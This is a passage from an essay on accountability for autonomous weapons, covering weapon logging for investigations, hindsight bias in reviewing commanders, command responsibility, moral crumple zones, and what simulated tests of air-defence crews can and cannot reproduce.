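When an attack goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what people knew. The weapon should record its mode and who ordered it, the software version, the sensor data, every label it gave a track, and what appeared on the screen. The screen record matters because a system can hold correct data that its operators never notice, as happened on the Vincennes. If recorders fail, as they reportedly did in the Patriot battalion that shot down an American F/A-18, investigators may be unable to establish what the operators knew.

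Complete logs also let investigators count the times a crew was right to hold fire, which they need to calculate a fair error rate. Devitt suggests that an uncrewed vessel's logbook could leave out long uneventful stretches so that people notice what matters. That makes sense for the supervisor's screen, but the force should keep the full record, because the software may fail to detect a near miss and leave it out as uneventful.

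Investigators can't tell from a log why somebody acted. A three-second pause before a shot could mean careful thought or distraction. They can learn more from voice recordings and early interviews, ideally held before witnesses have compared accounts or learned what the weapon hit.

People who know the outcome of a decision tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias is a particular problem when reviewers see only the decisions that ended badly. Suppose commanders make 1,000 sound decisions, each with a 2% chance of ending badly, and 50 careless ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, 20 of the sound decisions and 10 of the careless ones will end badly. A board that reviewed only those 30 cases and blamed the commander each time would be wrong in two cases out of three, and it would miss the 40 careless decisions that did no harm.

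A force can reduce the bias by giving reviewers a file that stops at the moment of decision and asking what they would have done. If every file came from a disaster, reviewers would guess the outcome, so the force should include similar cases that ended well. Units would therefore have to report near misses as well as accidents, which would extend the reporting system that Deveraux has proposed. Blind review is impossible after a famous accident, but the commander's written reasons would at least limit how far reviewers could assume that the commander knew what they know now.

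Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a military commander for crimes by forces under their control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, which a weapon can't do. If no human subordinate committed one, prosecutors would have to rely on the commander's own decision to use the weapon and show what the commander intended or knew at the time.

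Van Diggelen and colleagues describe how a person can become a scapegoat for faults in a system's design when the system hands over control without giving them enough time or information. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. To avoid blaming the operator unfairly, investigators should first establish whether the operator had a realistic chance to decide differently. If not, they should look at the people who designed the screen, wrote the rules or authorised the mode.

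### What simulation cannot reproduce

Reviews come too late to help the victims, so forces will continue to rely on simulated tests. Simulation can reproduce much of the confusion of battle. Devitt describes an experimental tool for wargames that adds errors to radar readings, delays messages and corrupts data. As in war, people then carry out orders the commander never intended.

A test can't reproduce the belief that a missile may be about to kill everyone aboard, or that a mistake will kill a plane full of passengers. The health professionals in the Dutch triage experiment rated the realism of its pressures at 76 out of 100, but they knew that no patient would die. People in a test may be braver than they would be in combat, or more careful because someone is watching.

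A test also cannot easily reproduce how rare attacks are. If one track in 10,000 is hostile and a crew sees 100 tracks a watch, it would take 2,000 watches to meet 20 hostile tracks. Tests therefore include far more attacks than real watches do, and crews that expect attacks fire more readily. A crew's *c* in a simulator may therefore be a poor guide to its threshold on a quiet watch. Its *d′* should carry over better, provided that the simulated tracks are as hard to tell apart as real ones and the crew is as alert as it would be on a real watch.

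Enemies also invent deceptions that test designers haven't thought of, so a crew that scores well on every deception in the test library can still be fooled by a new one.

A force could assess judgment under more realistic conditions by adding a few simulated tracks to ordinary watches, as airport security does when it adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray screens. Air-defence crews who knew about the practice might mistake a real missile for a test, or fire a real interceptor at a simulated track. Disabling the launchers would prevent crews from firing at simulated tracks, but would leave the site undefended unless another battery was covering it.
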